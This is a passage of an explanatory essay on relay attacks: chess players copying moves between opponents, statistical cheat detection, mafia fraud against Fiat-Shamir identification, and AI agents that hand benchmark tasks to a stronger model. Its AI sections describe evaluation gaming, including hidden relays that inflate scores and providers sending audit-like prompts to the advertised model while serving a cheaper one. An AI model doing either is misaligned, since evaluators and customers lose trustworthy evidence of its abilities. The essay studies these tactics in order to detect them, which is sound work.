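# Relay attacks on tests of competence: passing off another's answers as one's own

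## What a relay is and what a test of competence assumes

In a relay, a candidate passes a test by taking each question to someone who can answer it and handing in the reply as the candidate's own work. The standard example is a chess beginner who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) recounts that the mathematician John Conway described this in 1976. Security researchers later found the same structure in electronic proofs of identity. It also appears in tests of artificial intelligence, where one program can hand in the work of a stronger one.

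A relay involves three parties. The examiner poses the questions and gives the credit, and may be a teacher, a chess opponent, a lock that checks a key card, or a program that marks answers. The expert, human or machine, has the skill to produce the answers. The relayer carries messages between the two and may have no other skill. Because the examiner deals only with the relayer, the relayer gets the score that the expert earned. The expert may be an accomplice or may not know that an examiner exists.

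A relay may need to carry very little information. A chess move fits into 12 bits, according to the Stanford lecture *Computation for Puzzles and Games* (2022), with six bits for the square a piece leaves and six for the square it lands on. If the expert can watch the game live, the relayer doesn't have to pass on the questions, and a one-way signal is enough. The same lecture describes a player in 2015 who received such signals from a confederate and had a tiny video camera under his shirt.

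Security researchers mostly use "relay attack" and "mafia fraud" interchangeably for forwarding someone else's proof of identity, though some reserve "relay attack" for cases in which the go-between cannot alter the messages. That restriction makes little sense for tests of skill, since someone who rewords an expert's essay before handing it in is still relaying.

### The premise behind a score

An examiner judges a candidate by the answers the candidate submits. This assumes that the candidate also produced those answers, though few tests say so. In an exam hall, invigilators are there to ensure this. A test taken by post or over a network has no invigilators, but people tend to make the same assumption anyway.

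Proofs of identity show the gap clearly because they are so short. In a challenge-and-response protocol, the examiner sends a fresh random value, the challenge. The candidate combines it with a secret key and sends back the result, the response, which the examiner can check. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that this lets the examiner "establish that the claimant possesses and controls the secret". Strictly, a correct response establishes only that the secret was used to make it. Someone else, far from the candidate, may hold the secret.

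In *Multichannel protocols to prevent relay attacks*, Stajano, Wong and Christianson (2010) point out that an examiner may know that someone on the line holds the shared secret and still need proof that "you, the principal in front of me, are that someone". Encrypting the conversation does not supply that proof, because attackers can pass the messages along unchanged without reading them.

Even excellent answers do not, on their own, prove that the person giving them has the skill being tested. Suppose an expert gives answer *a* to question *q* with probability P(*a* | *q*). A relayer who forwards every question to the expert and returns every reply unchanged gives each answer with the same probability. Any mark that the examiner computes from the questions and answers alone therefore has the same distribution for the relayer as for the expert, whatever the marking scheme and however long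 the test.

In a hypothetical hard exam with 1,000 candidates, 80 are masters, 20 are novices with a master on the phone, and 900 are novices working alone, who fail. A hundred candidates pass, and one in five of them is a relayer. Doubling the number of questions makes a lone novice less likely to pass by luck, but 20 of the 100 who pass are still relayers. The exam shows that a master is behind every pass. To find out whether that master is the candidate, the examiner needs other evidence, such as how long the replies took, which machine sent them, or whose habits of phrasing they show.

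In 1981 Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could respond alike to everything anyone might ever say to them, yet one could be intelligent and the other not, because of how each arrives at its responses. Many philosophers disagree. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who held that a robot with the right behaviour would have as good a claim to understanding a language as a human speaker, whatever went on inside it. The relay problem doesn't depend on which view is right, because nobody doubts that real skill produced the answers in a relay, and the examiner is mistaken only about whose skill it was.

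### How AI tests are built

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text of its own, so it can answer questions, write software or hold a conversation. Other programs usually reach it through an API (application programming interface), a connection that accepts requests and returns replies. Users of an API can see the requests and replies but not the system that produces the replies, which they have to take on trust.

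An agent is a language model that can also act by using tools in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a search engine or a command line, reads the result, and chooses the next step. The software that supplies the loop and the tools is called the scaffold, or harness. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. So even when no one cheats, an agent's score measures the two combined.

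A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking them, which lets people compare systems. Agents usually attempt these tasks inside a sandbox, a computing environment that limits which files and networks they can reach. A sandbox serves roughly the same purpose as an exam hall, and both can have gaps that let in outside help.

Anthropic also separates the transcript of an attempt, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the final state of things. An agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation, so it is sensible to check the database. This check does not detect a relay, though, because the reservation exists no matter who made it. The transcript is a better place to look for a relay, provided it records the agent's external calls.

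According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an evaluation is rigorous only if it has both task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the target capability. Outcome validity means that the agent gets a positive mark if and only if it succeeds at the task. A relay violates task validity because the agent succeeds without the capability. Outcome validity still holds, since the answer is correct and the grader is right to accept it.

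Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score supports a claim about a capability only as long as the test keeps that capability necessary for success. They distinguish a benchmark's scoring, which assigns credit, from its verification, which provides evidence that the agent earned the credit in the way the claim implies. A benchmark can have faultless scoring but almost no verification.

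They also propose a measure of the damage, which they call the Mislead gap:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

Here S_exploit is the score an agent gets through a shortcut, and S_intended is its score on the same task without the shortcut. The formula applies directly to relays. If an agent solves 15% of a set of tasks alone and 85% by relaying an expert's answers, G is 0.70, and the 85% mostly reflects the expert's ability. In the paired comparisons that Shao and colleagues made on existing benchmarks, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. Those comparisons covered many kinds of shortcut, including published solutions. Because G can be computed only where a shortcut has already been found, the range indicates how badly a shortcut can distort a score, but not how often this happens.

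Their method also requires an auditor to show that the test left a shortcut available, that the agent used it, and that the affected answer received credit. An open line to an expert therefore doesn't count as a relay unless somebody uses it.

### Live relays, stored answers and imitation

A candidate can get someone else's answer in several ways, which call for different remedies. In a live relay, the expert works on the question during the test. If the answer is stored, the expert worked it out earlier and the candidate only looks it up. The candidate may also have trained on an expert's answers and learned to produce similar ones.

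In security, the stored answer corresponds to a replay attack, in which an impostor records a genuine exchange and plays it back later. The examiner can prevent this with a nonce, a challenge value that is never used twice with the same key, so an old recording won't answer a new challenge. A nonce is useless against a live relay, because the real key holder answers each new challenge.

AI evaluators often encounter stored answers. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hamin and Edelman use "solution contamination" for cases in which a model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution, such as an online walkthrough of a hacking exercise. Using new, unpublished tasks removes most of that problem, but it doesn't prevent an agent from sending those tasks to a stronger system.

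Block imagined the extreme case of stored answers, a machine built for the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The judge can say only finitely many things in a conversation of limited length, so programmers could in principle write out every possible conversation as a tree and store a sensible reply at each branch. The machine would pass by lookup alone, yet Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", a line Grant (2022) quotes in lecture slides.

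A machine that could in principle pass by memorising conversations would have to store an enormous number of them. If the judge had only 20 possible remarks at each turn, a conversation of 30 turns could take 20³⁰ paths, or about 10³⁹, and real judges have far more than 20 things to say. *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a blog post in reply to Block, concludes that no memorising machine could pass a Turing test. That seems right for open conversation, but a machine could memorise a benchmark of a few hundred public tasks, since the whole answer key fits in a small file. In a live relay, the relayer doesn't need to store any answers, because the expert can respond to whatever the judge thinks of next.

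Learning by imitation is different from relaying answers. In what engineers call distillation, one model, the student, learns by copying the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. After training, the student answers questions without the teacher, including ones the teacher never saw. If it answers them well, it has some of the skill and should get credit for it, just as a chess player who learned by studying a master's games isn't cheating by using what they learned. People may still dispute whether the student's makers had permission to copy, but that dispute is about rights and doesn't affect whether the score reflects the student's skill.

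Interfering with the candidate can distinguish these cases, at least in a thought experiment. Cutting the connection to the expert immediately reduces a relayer to its own level of competence but leaves an imitator's performance unchanged. Changing the questions causes a candidate who depends on a stored answer key to fail.

Real cases are less clear-cut. A relayer can save an expert's replies and look them up later. A student model may learn its teacher's style better than its teacher's reasoning, and do well only on questions that resemble its training questions. If its training questions included the benchmark's, it has in effect memorised an answer key, and its score on those questions deserves no more trust than a score obtained by lookup. An imitator's skill is a matter of degree, and the way to measure it is to test the imitator on new problems without access to the expert.

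### Hidden and declared relays, and sales under a false name

Many relays are disclosed. A company may build an agent around a cheap model that passes hard questions to an expensive one, and say so in the documentation. A defender of judging by behaviour could fairly say that the two models have the skill as a single system, and a score published under both names is accurate. The score misleads only when someone attributes it to the cheap model alone.

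A hidden relay need not be intended to deceive. An agent might consult a stronger model simply because the tool was there and no rule forbade it. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* argues that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's own intent. That seems the right standard for interpreting a score. Blame depends instead on what the rules said and what the agent or its makers could have known.

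In all these cases the relay makes a weak system look strong. The reverse also happens, when a seller advertises a strong model through an API but serves a weaker one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this model substitution in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* The substitute may be a smaller relative of the advertised model, a compressed copy that is cheaper to run, or a model from a different family. The obvious motive is to save money, though a provider might also do it to cope with heavy traffic. Customers of shadow APIs, which are unofficial resellers of well-known models, have even less information about which model is answering.

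Here the customer is the examiner, though customers usually don't think of themselves that way. Cai and colleagues state the customer's problem as a statistical test. Let P_spec(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the advertised model gives output *y* to prompt *x*, and P_actual(*y* | *x*) the probability that the service does. The provider is honest if the two agree on all the prompts customers send. A customer with trusted access to the advertised model can collect samples from both and compare them. This is more likely to expose a substitute than a perfect relay, because the substitute's answers come from a different source and may differ measurably. However, the differences can be slight, and the customer cannot inspect the provider's machines.

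A provider can also combine the two tricks by sending prompts that look like an audit to the model it advertised and all other prompts to the cheap one. During the audit, the provider is a relayer and the advertised model is the expert.

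## Playing two chess masters against each other

The chess trick needs two boards, with the beginner playing Black on one and White on the other. Suppose that Anna, a master, has White against the beginner, and that Boris, another master, has Black. The games then go like this:

1. The beginner waits for Anna's first move. She pushes a pawn to e4.
2. The beginner plays the same move, e4, against Boris.
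3. Boris thinks, and replies with a pawn to c5.
4. The beginner plays c5 against Anna, waits for her second move, and carries on in the same way until the games end.

Each master is the examiner on one board and, unknowingly, the expert on the other. The Stanford lecture poses this as a puzzle in which a scammer plays ten grandmasters, five as White and five as Black, and promises to win or draw at least half of the games. *Secure Implementation of Identification Systems* (Bengio, Brassard and colleagues, 1991) compares a fraud on identity checks to this trick.

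### Why each pair of boards yields one point

A win in chess earns 1 point, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Both boards start from the same position, so Anna's first move is also legal on Boris's board. After the beginner copies it, the two positions match again, and the same holds for every later move. Anna and Boris are therefore really playing a single game against each other, with Anna as White and Boris as Black.

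Let *r* be White's result in that game. The beginner has White against Boris and scores *r* there. Against Anna the beginner has Black and scores 1 − *r*. The total is

*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1

If Anna outplays Boris, the beginner loses to Anna and beats Boris. If they draw, the beginner draws both games. With *n* pairs of boards, the beginner always scores *n* points out of 2*n*, regardless of skill.

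The guarantee depends on the beginner copying everything faithfully, including resignations and draw offers. It can also fail if the beginner is too slow. The beginner's clock in the game against Anna runs while Boris thinks and while the beginner carries his move across, so the beginner could run out of time in a game that Anna and Boris would have finished.

The beginner cannot win on both boards of a pair, because Anna and Boris would both have to lose the same game. The trick also fails on a single board, because there is nobody to copy from. It does work against one opponent on two boards. In a fable in *Information, Processes and Games* (2016), the narrator beats or draws with Garry Kasparov by playing him once with each colour, so that Kasparov is in effect playing himself.

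### The copying strategy in other games

The argument also applies to games other than chess. Phillips, in *Playing Several Games at Once*, sets out a general version from John Conway's book *On Numbers and Games*. Conway considers games between two players, Left and Right, in which every line of play ends and a player who cannot move loses. The negative of a game *G*, written −*G*, is the same game with the players' roles reversed. In the sum of two games, the players take turns, and each turn consists of choosing one of the games and making a move in it.

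Conway's theorem is that whoever moves second can always win *G* + (−*G*). The second player can answer any move in one game with a matching legal move in the other. Since play must end, the first player eventually runs out of moves.

In one of Conway's examples, two players place dominoes on a squared board, Left vertically and Right horizontally. Suppose the only empty squares are a column of two, which only Left can fill, and a row of two, which only Right can fill. Whoever moves first fills one gap, the other player fills the other, and the first player is stuck. On a large, complicated region next to a copy of it turned through ninety degrees, the second player can likewise answer each move by copying it in the other region, even without knowing how to play the region well.

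Conway's copier wins by making the last move against a single opponent, who can choose which component to move in. The chess trick has different rules about whose turn it is, and chess has draws, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. The chess copier finishes level instead of winning. Both copiers, though, can answer moves they don't understand by using a reversed copy of the game.

Game semantics, a branch of theoretical computer science, treats a program as a strategy for playing against its surroundings. There the copying strategy, called copycat, plays two copies of a game *A* with the roles reversed on one of them. Abramsky (2013), in *Semantics of Interaction*, defines it as follows:

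copycat = { *s* : for every even-length opening part *t* of *s*, *t*↾*A*₁ = *t*↾*A*₂ }

Here *s* is a legal, even-length record of all the moves on both boards, and *t*↾*A*₁ is the part of *t* played on the first board. Under this definition, the two scoresheets are identical whenever the copier has just moved. Abramsky calls the copier a "buffer process" and illustrates it by setting Kasparov against another grandmaster, Nigel Short.

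Logicians are interested in copycat because it succeeds whatever the game is, just as the tautology "*A* or not *A*" is true whatever *A* is. The strategy also doesn't depend on earlier moves, as *In the beginning was game semantics* points out, so a player can switch to it whenever the two boards mirror each other. The opponents supply all the skill in the moves. According to *Information, Processes and Games*, copycat creates no information and passes exactly what it receives from one board to the other.

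A third board can break the strategy. Suppose the beginner has Black on two boards and White on one, and pairs the White board with one of the Black boards. The opponent on the remaining board may open with a different move, which the beginner has nowhere to copy and doesn't know how to answer. If the extra board is instead one where the beginner has White, the beginner can ignore it and still collect one point in total from the other two. In a real event, though, the beginner would lose the ignored game on time and score 1 out of 3.

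### Derren Brown's exhibition

The British illusionist Derren Brown, who had described his own chess in very unflattering terms, performed the trick on television in 2004 against nine strong British players. He aimed to win more games than he lost, which copying alone cannot achieve because it never yields more than half the points. According to ChessBase's *The magical chess experiment* (2004), Brown won four games, two of them against grandmasters, lost three and drew two.

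Brown explained at the end of the programme that he had paired off eight of the players and copied their moves. His result of four wins, three losses and two draws supports his account. Each pair with a winner gave him one win and one loss, and each drawn pair gave him two draws, so he had as many wins as losses in the eight paired games. His extra win must therefore have come on the ninth board, which leaves three decisive pairs and one drawn pair. The pairs gave him 4 points out of 8, and the ninth game made it 5 out of 9.

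An English chess coach, who writes as someone present at the filming, gives the most detailed account in the forum thread *Magician wins in chess against experts. How did he do this?* Brown seated the players in a circle, facing outwards. He collected a move from each of the four with White, walked round to make those moves against the four with Black, and then brought their replies back. The coach estimates that the games averaged 30 moves a side, so Brown carried about 240 moves, four at a time, over more than three hours. He hesitated once and made no mistakes.

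At least one player may have noticed the relay. Julian Hodgson, the top-rated grandmaster there, liked to open with the Trompowsky, which most leading players avoid. The coach recalls that another grandmaster, Chris Ward, grimaced when the opening appeared on his own board because he could tell he was facing Hodgson's moves.

Copying doesn't explain the ninth game, which Brown supposedly played by himself against the president of a university chess club. The coach thought Brown had played like an expert rated about 2200, winning with a fine attack followed by an endgame two pawns up. England had so few players that strong that the coach would have known Brown if he were one. The coach suspected that a strong player was secretly helping him, because the moves looked human rather than computer-made and the credits listed a suitable player. But the coach saw no earpiece and couldn't work out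 how the moves reached Brown.

According to a reader's letter that ChessBase printed with its article, the chess player Jon Levitt was convinced the whole event was a hoax and believed someone was telling Brown the moves in the ninth game. Some people in the forum thought Brown had simply beaten a weak club player. The evidence about the opponent's strength is poor, since the coach put the player's rating at about 1800 and the letter gives 2200. A hidden expert or an arranged game seems more likely to me than sudden mastery, but nobody has shown which it was.

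### Earlier stories

The trick was already old when Brown performed it. Most of the earlier cases survive as anecdotes, without dates or game records, and the details vary. In one that ChessBase retells, a weak player challenged Alexander Alekhine, a world champion, and his rival Efim Bogoljubov to separate games by post, with betting odds in the challenger's favour. If each master had staked two pounds against the challenger's one, for instance, the challenger would have lost one pound to the winner and collected two from the loser, making a profit whichever master won. The masters were friends, and the story goes that they met one day and realised what was happening.

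*Information, Processes and Games* includes a story in which two players conspired in the 1920s to copy Alekhine's moves from one board to the other, so that he would be playing himself. He noticed and offered one of them a tempting sacrifice. That player took it and stopped copying, and Alekhine easily won both games. The plan worked only because the player stopped copying. If he had relayed the sacrifice to the other board, Alekhine would have had to respond to it himself.

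In 1972 the magician Romark challenged Bobby Fischer and Boris Spassky, that year's world championship opponents, to play him simultaneously. Both declined, so the challenge shows only that Romark probably had the trick in mind, though ChessBase mentions it as another instance of the idea.

### What a rating makes of it

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. On the scale that Regan (2026), in *Chess Research and Public Interests*, gives, 1000 is a bright beginner, 1600 a good club player, 2200 a master and 2800 a contender for the world championship. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by *D* points, the expected score per game is

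*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Running the formula backwards turns a score into a performance rating, the rating at which that score would be par. For a fraction *p* of the points against opponents whose average rating is *R*, the performance rating is approximately

*R* + 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A pure copier scores *p* = ½, so the ratio of points won to points lost is 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the copier's performance rating equals the opponents' average. Brown's 5 out of 9 gives a ratio of 5/4, and 400 × log₁₀(1.25) ≈ 39, so he performed about 39 points above his opponents' average.

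A beginner rated 1000 should score about one point in every 3,160 games against eight masters who average 2400. By copying, the beginner scores four points in eight games, which is a performance rating of 2400. Against eight players who average 2700, the same beginner would perform at 2700. The Mislead gap *G* is about 0.50, because the copier scores 0.50 and would score almost zero unaided.

The formula also shows why people doubted Brown's ninth game. A player rated 1000 should average about one point per hundred games against an opponent rated 1800, and about one per thousand against an opponent rated 2200.

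### How chess catches borrowed moves

The simplest defence is to make the exhibitor play the same colour on every board. A beginner who has White on every board must move first in every game, so there is no opening move to copy. A reader commenting on Chess Daily News' *trick of the mind* guesses that this is one reason exhibitors usually play a single colour. The defence fails if the beginner is also playing Black elsewhere, perhaps on a website, and can copy moves from that game.

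Timing is another clue. An exhibitor normally replies at each board before walking to the next, but a copier has to play Anna's move against Boris and wait for his reply before answering her. Requiring a reply on the spot therefore stops the trick, and so does starting one game well before the other. If clocks record every move, they will show the copier taking longer against Anna whenever Boris takes longer to think.

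Comparing the scoresheets gives the clearest evidence of a relay. Unrelated games often begin with the same well-known moves, but if two games stay identical for 30 moves, the moves were almost certainly relayed between them. The comparison takes minutes, but an organiser who has only one of the scoresheets needs some other way to judge the player's moves.

That is the usual situation today, because most chess cheats get their moves from a computer program, called an engine, rather than from another opponent. A relayer with an engine can play a lone opponent and isn't limited to half the points. Regan lists the engine Stockfish 16 with a rating of 3544. Taken at face value, that implies an expected score of about 99% against a player rated 2700, although engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines. An AI agent with access to an engine can use it in the same way.

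The *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) of FIDE, the international chess federation, cover human help as well as machines. They define cheating to include the deliberate use of outside information or advice during a game, whether from books, notes, coaches or spectators. Moves copied from another board seem to fall under this definition.

### Regan's statistical test

FIDE's 2024 regulations approve only one statistical method, developed by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master. It compares the moves someone played with the moves expected of a player with the same rating in the same positions.

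An engine first gives a value to every legal move. Let δ*ᵢ* be the amount by which move *i* falls short of the best one. Regan's model then assigns each move a probability:

*pᵢ* = *p*₁^*eᵢ*, where *eᵢ* = exp((δ*ᵢ*/*s*)^*c*)

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the best move, and all the probabilities must add up to 1. The parameter *s* describes how sensitive the player is to small differences in value, and *c* describes how consistently the player avoids large mistakes. Regan fitted both parameters to games from 2010 to 2019 between players of nearly equal rating. A third parameter, left out here, adjusts for depth of thinking.

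Suppose a position has only two legal moves, and the weaker one has *e* = 2 for some player. Then *p*₁ + *p*₁² = 1, so the player finds the better move about 62% of the time. A stronger player is more sensitive to the difference between the moves, which raises *e*. If *e* is 4, the player finds the better move about 72% of the time.

Adding up these probabilities over many positions gives an expected number of best moves, and simulation gives the normal spread around it. The z-score is the difference between the actual and expected numbers, measured in standard deviations. Regan combines three z-scores, one for agreement with the engine's first choice, one that also counts moves of equal value, and one for the average value the player gave away. The University at Buffalo's *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* reports that the validation used millions of randomised trials with artificial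 "Frankenstein Players".

FIDE sets these thresholds:

| Evidence | z-score | Chance that an honest player reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics alone, in person | 5.00 | about 1 in 3.5 million |
| Statistics alone, online | 4.25 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Statistics in support of other evidence | 2.50 | about 1 in 160 |

Above 5.00 in person or 4.25 online, FIDE presumes that the player cheated, and in disciplinary proceedings the player has to rebut the presumption.

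The thresholds are high because few players cheat and many are tested. Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan's statistical system*, considers 1 in 10,000 a reasonable estimate of the rate of cheating in person. At that rate, 1,000 of every ten million performances would be by cheats. About 62,000 honest performances would score 2.50 or higher, but only about three would score 5.00 or higher. Regan puts the rate of online cheating nearer 1 in 50, so a lower threshold gives enough confidence there.

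Before the full test, Regan runs a quicker screening that scores every player on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The odds of a score of 70 are about 1 in 30,000, but FIDE's prize events produce nearly 100,000 results a year, so a few honest players will reach it. In 2023 the screening gave 75 to a player with a rating in the 1400s who had scored only 4 out of 9. Regan doesn't treat screening scores as grounds for judgment. The full test often lowers a high score because it accounts for positions in which the best move was obvious.

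How well the test can detect a relay depends on the gap in strength between the relayer and the expert. In Regan's figures, agreement with the engine rises only from 39% at a rating of 1400 to 61% at 2800. Suppose a 1400-rated player copies 2500-rated grandmasters through eight games of 30 moves, and the count starts at move 9, as it does in the screening. If agreement rises linearly with rating between Regan's figures, the player would match the engine about 30 times more than expected over 176 moves, for a z-score of roughly 4.6. That is slightly below FIDE's in-person threshold, but easily enough to support the evidence of a pair of identical scoresheets.

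For a player rated 2600 who borrows moves from someone rated 2800, the excess is about three matches per hundred moves. By the same rough method, reaching a z-score of 5 would take more than 6,000 moves. The full test uses more information and should do better, but a small gap in skill will always be hard to detect. Regan also estimates a rating directly from the quality of a player's moves, but even a long tournament leaves wide margins of error. For Anatoly Karpov's 18 games at Montreal in 1979, the estimate is 2625, plus or minus 155.

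A cheat can also try to evade the test by choosing at random among an engine's top three moves, or among all moves above some value, as *The Problem of Catching Chess Cheaters* (2014) describes. The cheat's moves then match the engine's first choice less often but still give away suspiciously little value, which Regan's third measure should detect. Consulting several engines helps less than one might expect, because Regan's model doesn't depend on identifying the program, as *Cheating at Chess* (2022) explains. For the same reason, the model can in principle detect moves borrowed from a human.

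Occasional help is much harder to catch. A strong player may need only a signal that the position contains an exceptional move, and can then find it unaided. In a comment on the same article, Regan accepts an estimate that one such hint per game, a single bit of information, is worth 150 rating points. Between equal players, that raises the expected score from 50% to about 70%. Regan also answers critics who say the method cannot work on grandmasters. An early version produced a z-score well over 2.50 from just 71 moves in four games by Feller, a grandmaster rated 2650.

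A high z-score shows that the moves were too good for the player's rating, but sometimes the rating is too low. A young player who has improved quickly but played few rated games will look stronger than expected even without help. Regan lists "pandemic lag" in updating ratings among the complications.

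## Relaying a proof of identity

Regan's test can catch a chess cheat because weak players usually play weak moves. An electronic proof of identity offers no such clue, because the rightful holder of a key card answers every challenge correctly, and so does anyone who relays the challenges to that card.

Cryptographers worked out in the 1980s that a relay can defeat a proof of identity, while discussing a new identification protocol by Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir. The protocol lets people identify themselves to a dishonest shopkeeper or border guard without revealing anything that would help him impersonate them later. It does this well, but it does not prevent relays.

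### The Fiat-Shamir protocol

*Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol* (Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio, 1987) describes the basic version of the protocol, in which an electronic passport proves to a border guard that it holds a secret number. The arithmetic is modulo *n*, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*. The authority that issues passports makes *n* by multiplying two large prime numbers, which it keeps secret. Anyone can square a number modulo *n*, but finding a square root is as hard as finding the two primes, which nobody can do in practice if the primes are large enough.

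A toy example uses *n* = 77, which is 7 × 11. The authority turns the holder's name and other details into a public value, say 23. Because it knows the primes, it can work out that 23 has the square roots 10, 32, 45 and 67 modulo 77. It stores the smallest, 10, in the passport as the secret. (The square of 10 is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23.) One round then goes like this:

1. The passport picks a random number, 8, and sends its square, 64. This is the commitment.
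2. The guard sends back a random challenge, either 0 or 1. Suppose it is 1.
3. For a challenge of 0, the passport would answer with the random number itself. For a challenge of 1, it first multiplies the random number by the secret. Since 8 × 10 = 80, which leaves 3, the answer is 3.
4. The guard squares the answer and gets 9. The guard also multiplies the commitment by the public value: 64 × 23 = 1,472, which is 19 × 77 + 9. Both calculations give 9, so the passport passes the round.

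In symbols, let *s* be the secret, *v* = *s*² the public value, *r* the random number, *t* = *r*² the commitment and *e* the challenge. The answer is *a* = *r* × *s*^*e*, and the guard checks that

*a*² = *t* × *v*^*e* (mod *n*)

An impostor who doesn't know the secret can prepare for either challenge, but not for both. To prepare for 0, the impostor sends the square of some number, as an honest passport does. To prepare for 1, the impostor first chooses an answer, say 5, then divides its square, 25, by 23 modulo 77 to get the commitment 58. If the guard then sends 1, the answer 5 passes, because 58 × 23 = 1,334, which also leaves 25 modulo 77. If the guard sends 0, the impostor needs a square root of 58 and, with a realistically large *n*, cannot find one. The impostor therefore passes a round with probability 1/2.

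An impostor can't improve on this by preparing more cleverly, because anyone who could answer both challenges to the same commitment could also compute the secret. For the commitment 64, the two correct answers are 8 and 3, and dividing 3 by 8 modulo 77 gives the secret, 10. An impostor's chance of passing 20 rounds is 1 in 1,048,576. A more general version gives each passport *k* secrets and sends *k* challenge bits at once, which cuts the impostor's chance to 1 in 2^*k* in a single round.

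The impostor's trick of working backwards also explains why the passport can safely take part. The commitment 58, challenge 1 and answer 5 look like the record of an honest round, yet nobody needed the secret to produce them. A guard who goes through a thousand honest rounds therefore collects only numbers that he could have made up himself. Cryptographers call such a proof zero-knowledge because it convinces the examiner that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. The guard is convinced because he saw the commitment before he chose the challenge, which a recording of the exchange could not prove to anyone else.

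### The mafia fraud

Shamir told *The New York Times* that he could go to a Mafia-owned store "a million successive times" and the owners "still will not be able to misrepresent themselves as me". This was true after he left, but Desmedt and colleagues showed that the owners could impersonate him while he was still in the store. They named the fraud after his remark.

Their version has four parties. A diner is about to pay in a restaurant whose owner belongs to a gang. Another gang member is at a jeweller's shop with a fake identity card linked by radio to the restaurant. The diner and the jeweller are honest and don't know about each other.

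When the diner gets ready to pay, the owner alerts the accomplice, who picks out a diamond and claims to be the diner. The diner's card sends its commitment, 64, to the restaurant's equipment, which forwards it by radio to the fake card and so to the jeweller. The jeweller's challenge, 1, goes back the same way, and the diner's card answers 3, just as it would if the challenge came from the restaurant. The gang passes this on, and the jeweller finds that the numbers match. The diner's card will answer correctly however many rounds the jeweller asks for.

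Here the diner's card is the expert, the jeweller is the examiner, and the two gang members together are the relayer. Both masters in the chess trick know they are playing a serious game, but the diner knows nothing about the purchase the card is being used for.

The gang's relay works without breaking the zero-knowledge property. If the gang offers the commitment 64 to another jeweller a week later, its recorded answer, 3, works only when the challenge is again 1, so the gang has the same even chance as any other impostor. Bengio and colleagues describe the forwarded answers as worthless once the exchange is over, but by then the accomplice has the diamond. Zero knowledge limits what a dishonest examiner can take away from a conversation, so it doesn't prevent a relay, which succeeds during the conversation.

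Fiat and Shamir had written that they could prove their scheme secure "even under the most adversarial conditions", assuming only that factoring large numbers is hard. The mafia fraud doesn't require factoring. Fiat and Shamir's proof shows that an impostor cannot convince the jeweller unless the secret is used, and in this fraud the customer in the restaurant uses it. Bengio and colleagues say only that the system is insecure unless the people who build it take extra precautions.

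The fraud is limited in practice because the gang must synchronise the two transactions. The accomplice has to be standing in front of the jeweller when the diner asks for the bill. A regular customer makes this much easier, so each of a million visits to a Mafia-owned store would give the owners another opportunity.

In the basic Fiat-Shamir scheme, the details behind the public value can include a physical description, which the guard or jeweller could compare with the person in front of them. Desmedt and colleagues point out that the gang would fail if examiners always checked a unique description and never made mistakes. But then the exchange of challenges would be unnecessary. The holder could read the secret aloud, because it would be useless to anybody with a different face or different fingerprints. Bengio and colleagues add that an ordinary signed document would also suffice, although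 a signature scheme with equally strong guarantees would have been less efficient. Zero knowledge is therefore most valuable where nobody can check the person reliably, which is also where a relay works best.

### When the key holder helps

The holder of the secret may knowingly take part in the deception. In Bengio and colleagues' example, one person helps another enter a country under the helper's name. The traveller relays each of the border officer's challenges to the helper by radio, and the helper sends back the answers. No restaurant owner is needed, because nobody has to trick the helper into answering. Bengio and colleagues named this the terrorist fraud because the results could be disastrous if the traveller were a terrorist.

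The helper could also just give the traveller the secret. Desmedt and colleagues call this renting a passport, and note that it gives the helper a perfect alibi, because the helper can commit a crime at home while border records show the same identity abroad. But the traveller can also commit crimes in the helper's name, and nobody will believe the helper's explanation, so they compare the arrangement to Russian roulette. Relaying answers is less risky for the helper, since the traveller never gets the secret and the helper can stop answering at any time.

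Bengio and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority should seal each owner's secret inside a tamper-proof card, so that owners never know their own secrets and cannot copy them for friends. An owner could still lend the card, or leave it connected to a radio and let it answer.

Many people proposed mutual identification, in which the shop must also prove its identity to the customer's card, as a cure for the mafia fraud. Bengio and colleagues found that this adds no protection, because the gang can forward messages in both directions. If the diner's card challenges the restaurant, the gang passes the challenge to the jeweller's equipment, which answers it correctly. The answer is good evidence, and correctly so, that a genuine jeweller is at the other end. A diner who saw the jeweller's name might well object, but an ordinary payment card has no screen to display it.

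### Identifying the key rather than the person

All these frauds exploit the weak connection between a secret and its owner. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, whom Bengio and colleagues quote, observed that a system without a physical check "is identifying the key rather than the individual". Schneier (1996), in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, also locates the weakness in the link between secret information and its owner.

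That link can fail when several people use the same secret. Bengio and colleagues, for example, imagine busy executives making "clones" of themselves to handle public relations. The link can also fail when one person has many secrets. In a later version of the protocol, by Feige, Fiat and Shamir, users choose their own secrets and register the public values. A tax cheat could therefore register several times under different names, and a criminal could identify himself to a witness under a spare name, commit the crime and never use that name again.

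A relay differs from both because it leaves the link intact. One person has one secret, which never leaves its card, and the official register is correct. Making the secret longer or harder to steal therefore doesn't help.

### Chip-and-PIN cards

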